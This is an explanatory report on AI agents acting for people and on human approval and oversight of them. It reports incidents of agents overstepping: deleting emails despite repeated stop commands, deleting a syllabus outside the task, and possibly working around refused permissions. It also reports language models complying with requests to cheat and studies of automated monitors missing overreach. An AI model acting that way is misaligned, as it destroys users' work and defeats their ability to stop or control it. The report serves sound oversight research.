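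The two accounts conflict less than the argument suggests. A misconfigured role lets someone delete an environment but doesn't make them do it, and Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose the deletion. If it did, and an engineer with the same permissions would have made a smaller repair, the outage was a joint error, because the engineers assumed the permissions were narrower than they were and the agent made a choice that only the wider ones allowed. If an engineer would have deleted the environment too, Amazon is right to call it user error. The published accounts don't show which is true.

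Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems, which suggests that this check was missing. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for its coding tool, which may have encouraged engineers to delegate work whether or not it suited an agent.

### The emails that kept disappearing

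Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, tried OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on a small test inbox. It worked well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In February 2026 she gave it access to her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and a screenshot of the conversation.

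An agent can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation grows too long, the software shortens the earlier part, a step called compaction. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she believes her instruction to wait was lost during compaction. The agent then began running commands to trash everything from before 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep.

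At 6:00 pm Yue asked the AI agent from her phone what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands until she ran to her computer and shut the program down. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

Yue had assumed that an instruction that worked on the test inbox would work on the real one, and that she could stop the agent by messaging it. Both the instruction and the stop messages were only text for the agent to process. She had no way to stop the agent from her phone outside the conversation, and its access to her email allowed deletion from the start. With permission to read but not delete, the agent could have lost the instruction without doing any damage.

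When she later asked whether it remembered the instruction, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just repeated the instruction, so the reply can't show what text was in the agent's context while it was deleting. It therefore doesn't disprove her explanation, though it seems to contradict it.

### A syllabus deleted over lunch

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes, then went to lunch. He returned to a message from Claude saying that it had accidentally deleted his final autumn syllabus and a year of class notes, and had not restored them. According to the rest of the message, quoted in NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*, the page check had found one wrong citation, to page 485 instead of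 484, which Claude had not corrected.

Baude could reasonably assume that renumbering pages would change only the page numbers. But the agent could delete files as well as edit them, and it had access to a syllabus that was not part of the job. Neither NDTV nor Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* explains which operations led to the deletion. Giving the agent a copy of the notes to work on would have kept the originals safe.

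Baude fared better than Lemkin in two ways. The agent correctly reported what it had deleted, and Baude restored everything from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files. Backups can also fail. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, a Swedish reality show lost its finished edit weeks before broadcast in autumn 2026, reportedly after the production company gave an AI agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human factors and a failed backup system but did not entirely rule out a role for AI.

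Files are also easier to restore than money. Devvret Rishi of the software company Rubrik told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. After the double payment, the accounts employee has to ask the supplier for the money back, because restoring a backup won't reverse the transfer.

Nobody knows how often delegated tasks go wrong like this. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by Cyera, which sells security software for AI, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report on the study, Cyera examined 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. It recorded actual damage in 137 cases, including 65 with deleted data. The agent nearly always had access to a command line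 or code repository and had not asked anyone to confirm dangerous commands. Public reports favour dramatic failures, and the figures don't count the tasks that went well.

### When a vague goal makes honest people cheat

Lemkin, Yue and Baude all lost out when an agent did something they had not wanted. A vague instruction can also benefit the person who gives it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a game in which people could earn more by lying. Participants saw ten die rolls and reported each one, earning 1 cent for a 1, 2 cents for a 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which earned 35 cents in total if reported honestly and 60 cents if all reported as sixes.

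The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and each of the other three used a different method to instruct a simple program to report for them. The table shows how many were honest.

| Who reported, and how | What a participant had to do to cheat | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report a number higher than the roll | about 95% |
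| A program following explicit rules | Write a rule such as "when the roll is 1, report 6" | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Choose a set of examples with inflated reports | about 50% |
| A program with a goal | Turn a dial away from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study had 801 participants, and those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

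Each person was in only one group, so the researchers did not see anyone switch from honest to dishonest. But random assignment makes the groups comparable, so if about 5% of people cheat when they report for themselves, about 5 in every 100 people with the dial would have cheated anyway. Since 85 in 100 chose a setting other than full accuracy, roughly 80 or more of those 85 would have been honest on their own.

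That 85% includes people who set the dial just one notch from full accuracy, because the researchers counted every other setting as at least partial cheating. The main results held when the researchers compared the sizes of the reported rolls instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how bad people feel about lying. Someone who writes a rule to report a 6 for every 1 has spelled out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the program and still feel fairly honest. This can't be the whole explanation, because honesty was also about 20 points lower with explicit rules than without delegation, a result the researchers had not expected. They also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers.

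This is a clear case of harm that neither party would have produced alone. Most people with the dial would have reported honestly themselves. The program had no stake in the money. It converted the dial's position into a target total and adjusted rolls at random until they reached that total, but left them unchanged when the dial was set to full accuracy. The false reports arose only when a person who wanted a little more money set the dial accordingly, and nothing on the dial mentioned lying.

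The experiment also meets the earlier test for a joint error, which is whether changing only the handover would remove it. With the same task and the same kinds of people, replacing the dial with explicit rules raised honesty from about 15% to 75%. "Error" is a slightly odd word here, though, because the participants got the extra cents they had asked for, at the researchers' expense.

### Cheating in plain words

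People usually instruct today's agents in sentences, and doing so did not have the same effect as using the dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and an AI agent. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Participants described about 25% of their instructions as requests for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. There was no evidence that they asked AI agents to cheat more often than human agents.

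The agents' behavior differed more than the instructions did. When told to cheat fully, the language models GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. About half of the human agents refused, even though they earned money for complying. In a similar experiment on declaring income for tax, the models complied about 60% of the time, still more often than people did. A colleague's reluctance can stop a dishonest request, and delegating to an AI may remove that check too. All four models are now old, so current models may behave differently.

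An office goal such as "keep this month's costs down" is like the dial in that it specifies a result but not a method. Applying the experiments to offices is still an inference, because participants could gain at most 25 cents and nobody they knew would lose anything as a result.

Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people behaved more prosocially when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where group members must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. People also used delegation to avoid being generous before they had AI. In an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, which the paper cites, people choosing a human agent to share out money tended to pick those who would give the least away.

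## Can a person approve an agent's actions reliably?

People are unreliable at approving an agent's actions when approval requests are frequent and show only the command to be run. In a test with 1,053 people, about one in seven stopped a clearly dangerous command. People did better in a study that described each action in plain words, but they still approved many actions that nobody had asked for. Experienced users tend to approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often. It isn't yet clear whether this protects them better.

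### From proposal to permission

In a coding agent, an AI model proposes each action, and an ordinary program around it, called a harness, carries the action out. The approval prompt comes in between:

1. The model proposes an action, such as deleting a file.
2. The harness compares the action with its rules. Some actions go ahead at once, and others need permission.
3. If the action needs permission, the harness pauses and shows the person the command.
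4. The person allows it, refuses it, or tells the harness to stop asking about commands of that kind.
5. The harness runs the command or reports the refusal to the model, which then proposes its next action.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a single session can go through hundreds of these rounds. Designers can change how many reach the person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of such systems, lists the main choices, including which actions trigger a prompt, whether an approval covers one action or a whole plan, and how much the prompt shows about the action.

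To decide well whether to approve a command, a person has to work out what it will change, whether anyone could undo the change, and whether the task calls for it, but the approval prompt often shows only the command.

### Why a short command can hide its effect

Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt for "python3 setup.py". This command runs whatever instructions are in the file setup.py. The file might install a program or delete a folder, and the prompt would look the same either way. To know which, the person would have to read the file and any other files it uses.

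A reviewer can misread a command even when all of it is visible. In one incident from the same study, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". That character is also shorthand for the user's home folder, and the agent left out the backslash or quotation marks that would have marked it as a file name, so the command deleted the home folder. To catch the error, a reviewer would have had to notice that omission.

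Long commands can be just as hard to judge, even when they do very little. A user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The prompt also had an option to skip future approvals for "sed -i", a command that can edit any file the user can, so choosing it would have approved far more than the change on the screen.

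The accounts employee would face the same difficulty even if no code were involved. A single prompt that read "Run the month-end payments?" would not include the packaging supplier's name. Forty separate prompts would show the name twice, which might remind the employee of the telephone call, but only if they were still reading the prompts by then.

### One dangerous command in a long session

Approval fatigue is the decline in people's attention to approval prompts as the prompts accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment measuring it. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only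 the displayed text had changed.

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode on the same commands. Auto mode uses a separate AI model to block actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures in the table follow by subtraction.

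| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed to get past both the check and the tester, 110 would have succeeded instead of 116, so the testers would have added very little to the check. They would have stopped about 16 of those 116 commands, rather than six, if their misses had been independent of the check's. The commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to catch too, and this correlation between errors limits what a second reviewer can add.

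Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed about the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who clicked through quickly would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could explain some of the drop.

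Fatigue also can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may never have read the commands closely, or may not have understood them.

### Fifty harmful requests

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, a person accepted 40 of the AI's 50 wrong outputs. The table applies the rates from Anthropic's experiment to 50 harmful requests.

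| Reviewer | Catch rate | Stopped out of 50 | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester early in a session | about 17% | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 6.8 | 43.2 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| Automated check | 89% | 44.5 | 5.5 |

At the average rate, about 43 of the 50 would pass, assuming the requests are as easy to recognise as those in the experiment.

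### How far the experiment can be trusted

With 1,053 testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The setting raises more serious doubts, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Someone who believes that nothing real can be lost has little reason to refuse a destructive command. A developer protecting months of work would know which folders mattered and would probably look harder. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated are often more careful, and real mistakes are not always as obvious as these commands were.

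Anthropic also had a product decision to justify, since it published the experiment when it announced that auto mode would replace manual approval as the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. The announcement doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. The catch rate means little without that figure, because a tester could catch every dangerous command by refusing all commands, but would then get no work done.

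Anthropic's earlier engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports both kinds of error for the automated check. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff, and it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to go further than the user wanted. The 52 cases are a small sample, but they suggest that the check may do somewhat worse on everyday overreach than on the commands in the experiment.

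In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly counted the user's instruction as consent. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants the agent to tidy a proposed code change, but has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Human review can help most with these misses, because the person who gave the instruction knows what they meant. The check would probably have let both packaging payments through, since the employee had asked the agent to pay all open invoices.

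Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but the comparison has two limitations. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved manually may have been doing riskier work, and an AI model graded the harm.

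Even with its check in place, the company advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and the engineering article calls the check "arguably a regression" for anyone who actually examines every action. The experiment therefore poorly estimates how well an attentive developer would do on their own project. But to match the check, such a developer would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did.

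### Careful reviewers who approve without looking

Independent researchers have mostly asked developers what they do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

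The survey asked about seven kinds of action, so a person could easily be counted as approving at least one without close review. For each kind, the share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Skipping close review can be reasonable when the action is familiar and harmless, and Wu and colleagues describe it as a habit rather than a mistake.

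They attribute the gap to the different kinds of judgement that code and actions require. A developer reviewing code can reread a finished text, while one approving an action has to predict its effect in the middle of other work. Some effects never show up in the code, as when an agent reads a password file. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed between two versions of a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. Only 20% of all respondents kept or examined a log of what their agents did.

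Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to report often approving some actions without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%). The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. For most kinds of action, developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than others did. The survey was taken at one time, so it can't show what caused either pattern. Some developers may have learned of the problems through their own lax review.

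Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (some gave more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the requests defeated the purpose of working faster: "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described reading nothing when they had three hours to deliver a piece of work.

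About 77% of these practitioners said they check more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they look harder at anything unexpected. If so, they are most careful where mistakes do the most harm, and an average over all prompts would understate how careful they are. But people tend to overestimate their own diligence. In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully.

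A refusal can be unreliable too. One interviewee turned down several requests, and the agent then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. Salerno and colleagues note that refusing one action does not rule out other ways of reaching the same result.

### Requests in plain words

People can do much better than Anthropic's testers under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the tasks. Every request described the action in everyday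 language, including the amount of money or the recipient.

Some participants had to approve each action separately. They refused 59.6% of the actions that went too far and about 6% of the required ones. Among the actions that went too far, they let the assistant call the airport 88% of the time but let it announce publicly that they were travelling only 21% of the time. They approved each of the other five about a third of the time.

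The catch rate was more than four times as high as in Anthropic's experiment, but plain wording may not be the reason. More than a third of the requests went too far, so participants often had something to refuse, whereas harmful requests at work are probably rare. Eighteen prompts also leave little time for fatigue to build up. The actions were different too, and some people might have welcomed $12 travel insurance they hadn't requested. No real money or data was at stake.

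In another group, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the requests that went too far, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each request separately. Yan can't say why, partly because this group saw only the requests covered by their own "ask" rules. But choosing "ask" doesn't protect people from a request they then approve. Participants in every group felt about equally in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how well they were protected.

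### Why people turn the prompts off

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the earlier engineering article. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because if one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That is plausible, because a plan is written in ordinary language and users know what they want done. But users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and changing the plan is easy before work has begun. An approved plan also doesn't specify every command the agent will run.

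Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had used a mode that skips all permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. Many users had written rules that let any Python command run, which would include the command in the setup.py example.

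People might give up because they may spend many hours answering prompts for each harmful request they stop. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each request when they had to approve all of them. At that pace, a person would take about 111 hours to answer 50,000 requests, of which 50 would be harmful if the rate were one in 1,000. At the testers' catch rate, they would stop about seven of those 50, or one for every 16 hours of work. That could still be worthwhile if each harmful request would destroy a company's records, but not if it would only misplace a file.

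Turning the prompts off has its own risks. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Most were incidents with confirmed harm, and the rest were demonstrated or possible weaknesses. They judged that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, so there was no prompt to read. In 31, the prompt did not give enough information to judge the action. Six reports fall into both groups. Most of the 105 are therefore not evidence that people misjudge the prompts they read.

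The researchers attribute this to answering hundreds of prompts per session, although the reports don't show how many of these users had grown tired and how many never wanted prompts. User review was the least common of the three causes they counted. The model's behaviour contributed to 168 reports and weaknesses in the harness to 218. Like Cyera's count of incidents, theirs leaves out the tasks that went well.

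Salerno and colleagues warn designers that the same habit is also a risk in systems that learn from past approvals which actions to allow automatically. If people clicked "allow" because they were tired or late, such a system would go on to allow similar actions without asking.

### Watching instead of approving

Someone who stops answering prompts may still be supervising the agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers studied Claude Code users before auto mode became the default. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, that rose to more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common. People with about ten sessions behind them interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users around 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

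Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and a law requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

The reasons people intervene give this view some support. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). These problems depend on what the person wanted, so the person can judge them better than an automated check can. They are also hard to judge by reviewing one command at a time.

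Watching the agent is often practical, too. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Most people can more easily answer a question such as which of two approaches to take than judge whether a script is safe. But Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

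But the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of better oversight. People who turn approvals off can no longer object by refusing an action, only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if they were paying no more attention than before. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The figures are also averages across users, so the people who interrupt most may not be the ones who have turned approvals off.

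The figures also don't show that people interrupt at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 34% of Wu's developers said a risky or destructive command was a reason they stepped in. Developers who gave their agents more freedom were no more likely to use other safeguards, and they more often approved actions without close review. In Salerno's survey, 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents mid-task, but 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

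None of these studies directly compared approval prompts with live monitoring by giving each to a different group overseeing the same work and counting the harmful actions each group stopped before they did damage. Until one does, the best guide to choosing between them is probably whether the action can be undone. If an agent edits files that have saved earlier versions, a person who interrupts a minute late loses only a minute's work, so reading every command beforehand is a poor use of attention. Most agent actions may be reversible. When Anthropic had a model classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its systems, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

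Payments are different because an accounts employee watching the assistant work through the forty invoices would see the packaging supplier's name only as that payment went out. Interrupting then would stop only later payments.

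## Does shared responsibility make people check less?

People sometimes check less when they share responsibility with a colleague or a machine, but two checkers still usually catch more errors than one. In the best-known experiment on "AI employees", managers found fewer errors only if their companies already listed AI agents on the organisation chart. A legal duty of human oversight can help if the overseer has the time and authority to stop the system, but otherwise it mainly determines who is blamed.

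### Three checks on paper

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when each party checks less carefully because it assumes someone else is checking. Psychologists also use the term social loafing for putting less effort into a task in a team than alone.

Suppose the company in the invoice story also requires the employee's manager to sign off the month's payments. The payments are now supposed to go through three checks: the assistant compares each invoice with the ledger, the employee reviews the list, and the manager signs. But the employee closes the message unread because the assistant has matched every invoice and the manager will see the total anyway. The manager signs because the employee ran the payments and the assistant reported no mismatch. The assistant's comparison relies on a ledger that the employee was supposed to keep up to date, and nobody compares the invoices with the deliveries.

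Simple arithmetic explains why companies still like second checks. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives an example in which one person spots 70% of faults, so two people working independently should spot 91% (both miss only 30% × 30% = 9%). If each relaxed because of the other and spotted only 45%, together they would spot about 70%, no more than one careful person. Loafing therefore has to be severe before a second checker becomes useless, provided the two still miss different faults.

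### When a machine has inspected first

*Lean back or lean in?* (2023), an experiment at the Technical University of Berlin, tested whether people inspect less carefully when a machine has inspected first. For about 90 minutes, 42 students looked for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. They had to uncover each picture bit by bit with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much they looked at and for how long. Some worked alone, and the rest received boards on which a robot arm had apparently already marked the defects. The robot's marks covered all 72 defects in the first three-quarters of the session, then missed five of the last 24.

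Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, compared with 4.2 for students who worked alone. Yet both groups uncovered about as much of each board and spent about as long on it. The researchers suspect that the students who worked after the robot looked at the defects they missed without taking them in, as pilots have done with cockpit displays.

This is weak evidence for diffusion of responsibility specifically. Both groups said they felt responsible for the task, and students who had just seen the robot make 72 correct marks in a row had good reason to relax, whoever was responsible. The difference is also uncertain, since chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, based on a two-sided test of the reported statistic. The students with the robot still did better overall. Assuming they left its correct marks in place, they and the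 robot together found about 22 of the last 24 defects, while students working alone found about 80% of defects, or 19 in 24.

In experiments by Cymek, people searched images for rare targets, either alone or in pairs, with one person inspecting after the other. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, there was no sign of loafing. When the marks were visible, second inspectors searched for less time than first inspectors, but they found as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. In both cases, pairs found more targets than people working alone.

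Earlier studies that Cymek reviews had less reassuring results. In one, the second person to check a document spent less time on it and missed more errors, but only when the first checker was highly reliable. In another, two people monitored an automated chemical plant at the same time, and each checked so few of its decisions that together they checked no more than one person did alone.

### The "AI employee" experiment

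*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary March draft from Boston University and the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG), tests whether the name a company gives its AI affects how carefully managers check its work. The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 23% of whom said their company listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. In the experiment that followed, 813 managers who passed an attention check had 20 minutes to review five documents with built-in errors. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to be told that the documents came from an AI tool they used, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex.

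Managers then divided the blame for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI and the company's leaders. They could also ask for another reviewer, once for free and once with money at stake. In the second version, a request earned money if the manager had found fewer than half the errors and cost money if they had found most of them. The researchers relied mainly on this version because almost everyone asked when it was free, and the table uses it too. Outside the AI tool columns, the table's figures are the AI tool averages plus the estimated effects.

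| | All managers: AI tool | All managers: AI employee | AI on the chart: AI tool | AI on the chart: AI employee | AI on the chart: human employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 41% | 41% | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| Asked for another reviewer | 46% | 49% | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Blame on the manager | 59% | 57% | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| Blame on the AI | 14% | 17% | 19% | 27% | about 0% |

Across all managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The effects appeared only among managers whose companies already had AI agents on their org chart. Press coverage often leaves this out, and so does BCG's own summary. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors, without mentioning that only a minority of managers showed this drop. *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass's summary from the Massachusetts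 Institute of Technology, does report the lack of an overall effect.

This result appears only in a subgroup, so it needs more caution than one found in the whole sample. If 23% of the final sample had AI on the chart, each group had only about 60 such managers. Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern for company size, industry or managers' own use of AI, so the chart is less likely to be just a proxy for one of these. The evidence on blame is weaker than the evidence on errors, because the difference from other companies is significant only at the 10% level.

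Besides the label, the groups also differed in how long the AI had supposedly been in use. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had supposedly been on the team for six months. Some managers may have checked ALEX-3 less because they assumed it had proved reliable over that time.

The requests for another reviewer can also be read in two ways, as avoiding responsibility or as recognizing a poor check. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, quotes Matthew Kropp of BCG calling this "passing the buck". In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles similarly explains that managers felt the work was already not their job. But managers who had found only 30% of the errors were often right to ask for help, and the payment scheme rewarded them for it. By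 the draft's own measure, the AI employee label made their requests match their actual performance better. They may have checked badly and known it, which would still be a problem in an office where the next reviewer reasons the same way or where there is no next reviewer.

### People can also take more of the blame

Other experiments suggest that working with AI makes people feel more responsible. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people in four studies to imagine a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The story didn't show which member had caused the mistake. People gave the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was another person. This held even when they imagined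 being the human member. The researchers attribute this to people seeing an AI as less free to choose what it does.

These results conflict less with the "AI employee" experiment than they seem to. Nyilasy's team compared an AI partner with a human one, while Wiles mainly compared two labels for an AI. The bank studies also measured only how people assign responsibility after a mistake, and participants had nothing to check. The accounts employee, for example, could skip checking the list on the last day of the month and still feel entirely to blame when the supplier's statement arrives.

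### Business leaders disagree about who should answer

In October 2026, the Wharton School and the consultancy GBK Collective published *The Adaptive Advantage*, a survey of more than 1,000 business leaders. Entrepreneur reported that about a quarter of them thought the employee using an AI agent should answer for a consequential mistake it makes, about a quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team. About 10% chose the vendor, and about 10% were unsure.

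Such disagreement could mean that nobody checks. As a rough calculation, suppose that a company's employee, manager and risk officer each hold one of these views at random, in the survey's proportions. Each then has a 75% chance of naming somebody else, so there is a 42% chance (0.75³) that none of the three thinks they would be responsible for the mistake. Colleagues probably agree more than strangers in a survey do, and a company can assign a check without deciding who takes the blame. But many companies seem to have done neither. *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a report on the survey in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, quotes the survey's co-author Jeremy Korst as saying that senior leaders most often answer that they have never thought about who would be responsible.

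The same companies depend heavily on people to catch mistakes. In the Wharton survey, 48% of managers let AI do work that a person must approve before anyone uses it, and another 35% use AI for suggestions or drafts and leave the decision to a person. Only 17% let it act alone with monitoring or spot checks.

Surveys disagree about who is to blame partly because they ask different people and offer different answer choices. In a survey by ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, the most common answer was the board or executives (28%), followed by "I don't know" (20%). Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* adds that only 2% blamed the vendor.

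Workato, which sells software for controlling AI agents, commissioned a survey of 1,001 senior technology decision-makers in the United States in May 2026. Three in four thought their own department's leaders would have to answer if an agent broke company rules, exposed data or harmed a customer, as Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) reports. Yet six in ten also agreed that their department had never formally approved most of the agents in use. Workato gains from this worry, but the answers show a real mismatch between blame and control.

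### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes people caught in that mismatch as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over it, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

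One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, which became the focus of much of the public discussion. Elish asks people to consider also the design that gave the pilots control when they were least prepared for it. Bainbridge had earlier made a similar complaint about operators having to take over when automation fails.

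The accounts employee is only partly in this position. They forgot to cancel the old invoice and closed the message unread, and both mistakes were their own. But other people decided that the assistant could send money without checking delivery records, and gave the employee the payroll, a tax return and forty invoices on the same afternoon. An investigation that starts from the payment instruction will find the employee's name on it and may stop there. The company would then discipline the employee but leave the next one with the same assistant and deadline.

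Fear of blame could make people check more carefully, but only if they have the means to check. Even then, Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that the reward needed to keep people checking rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

### Does a legal duty of oversight help?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and border control, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

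For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 also requires, with some exceptions, that two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because second inspectors in Cymek's experiments cut their search time only when they could see what the first inspector had marked.

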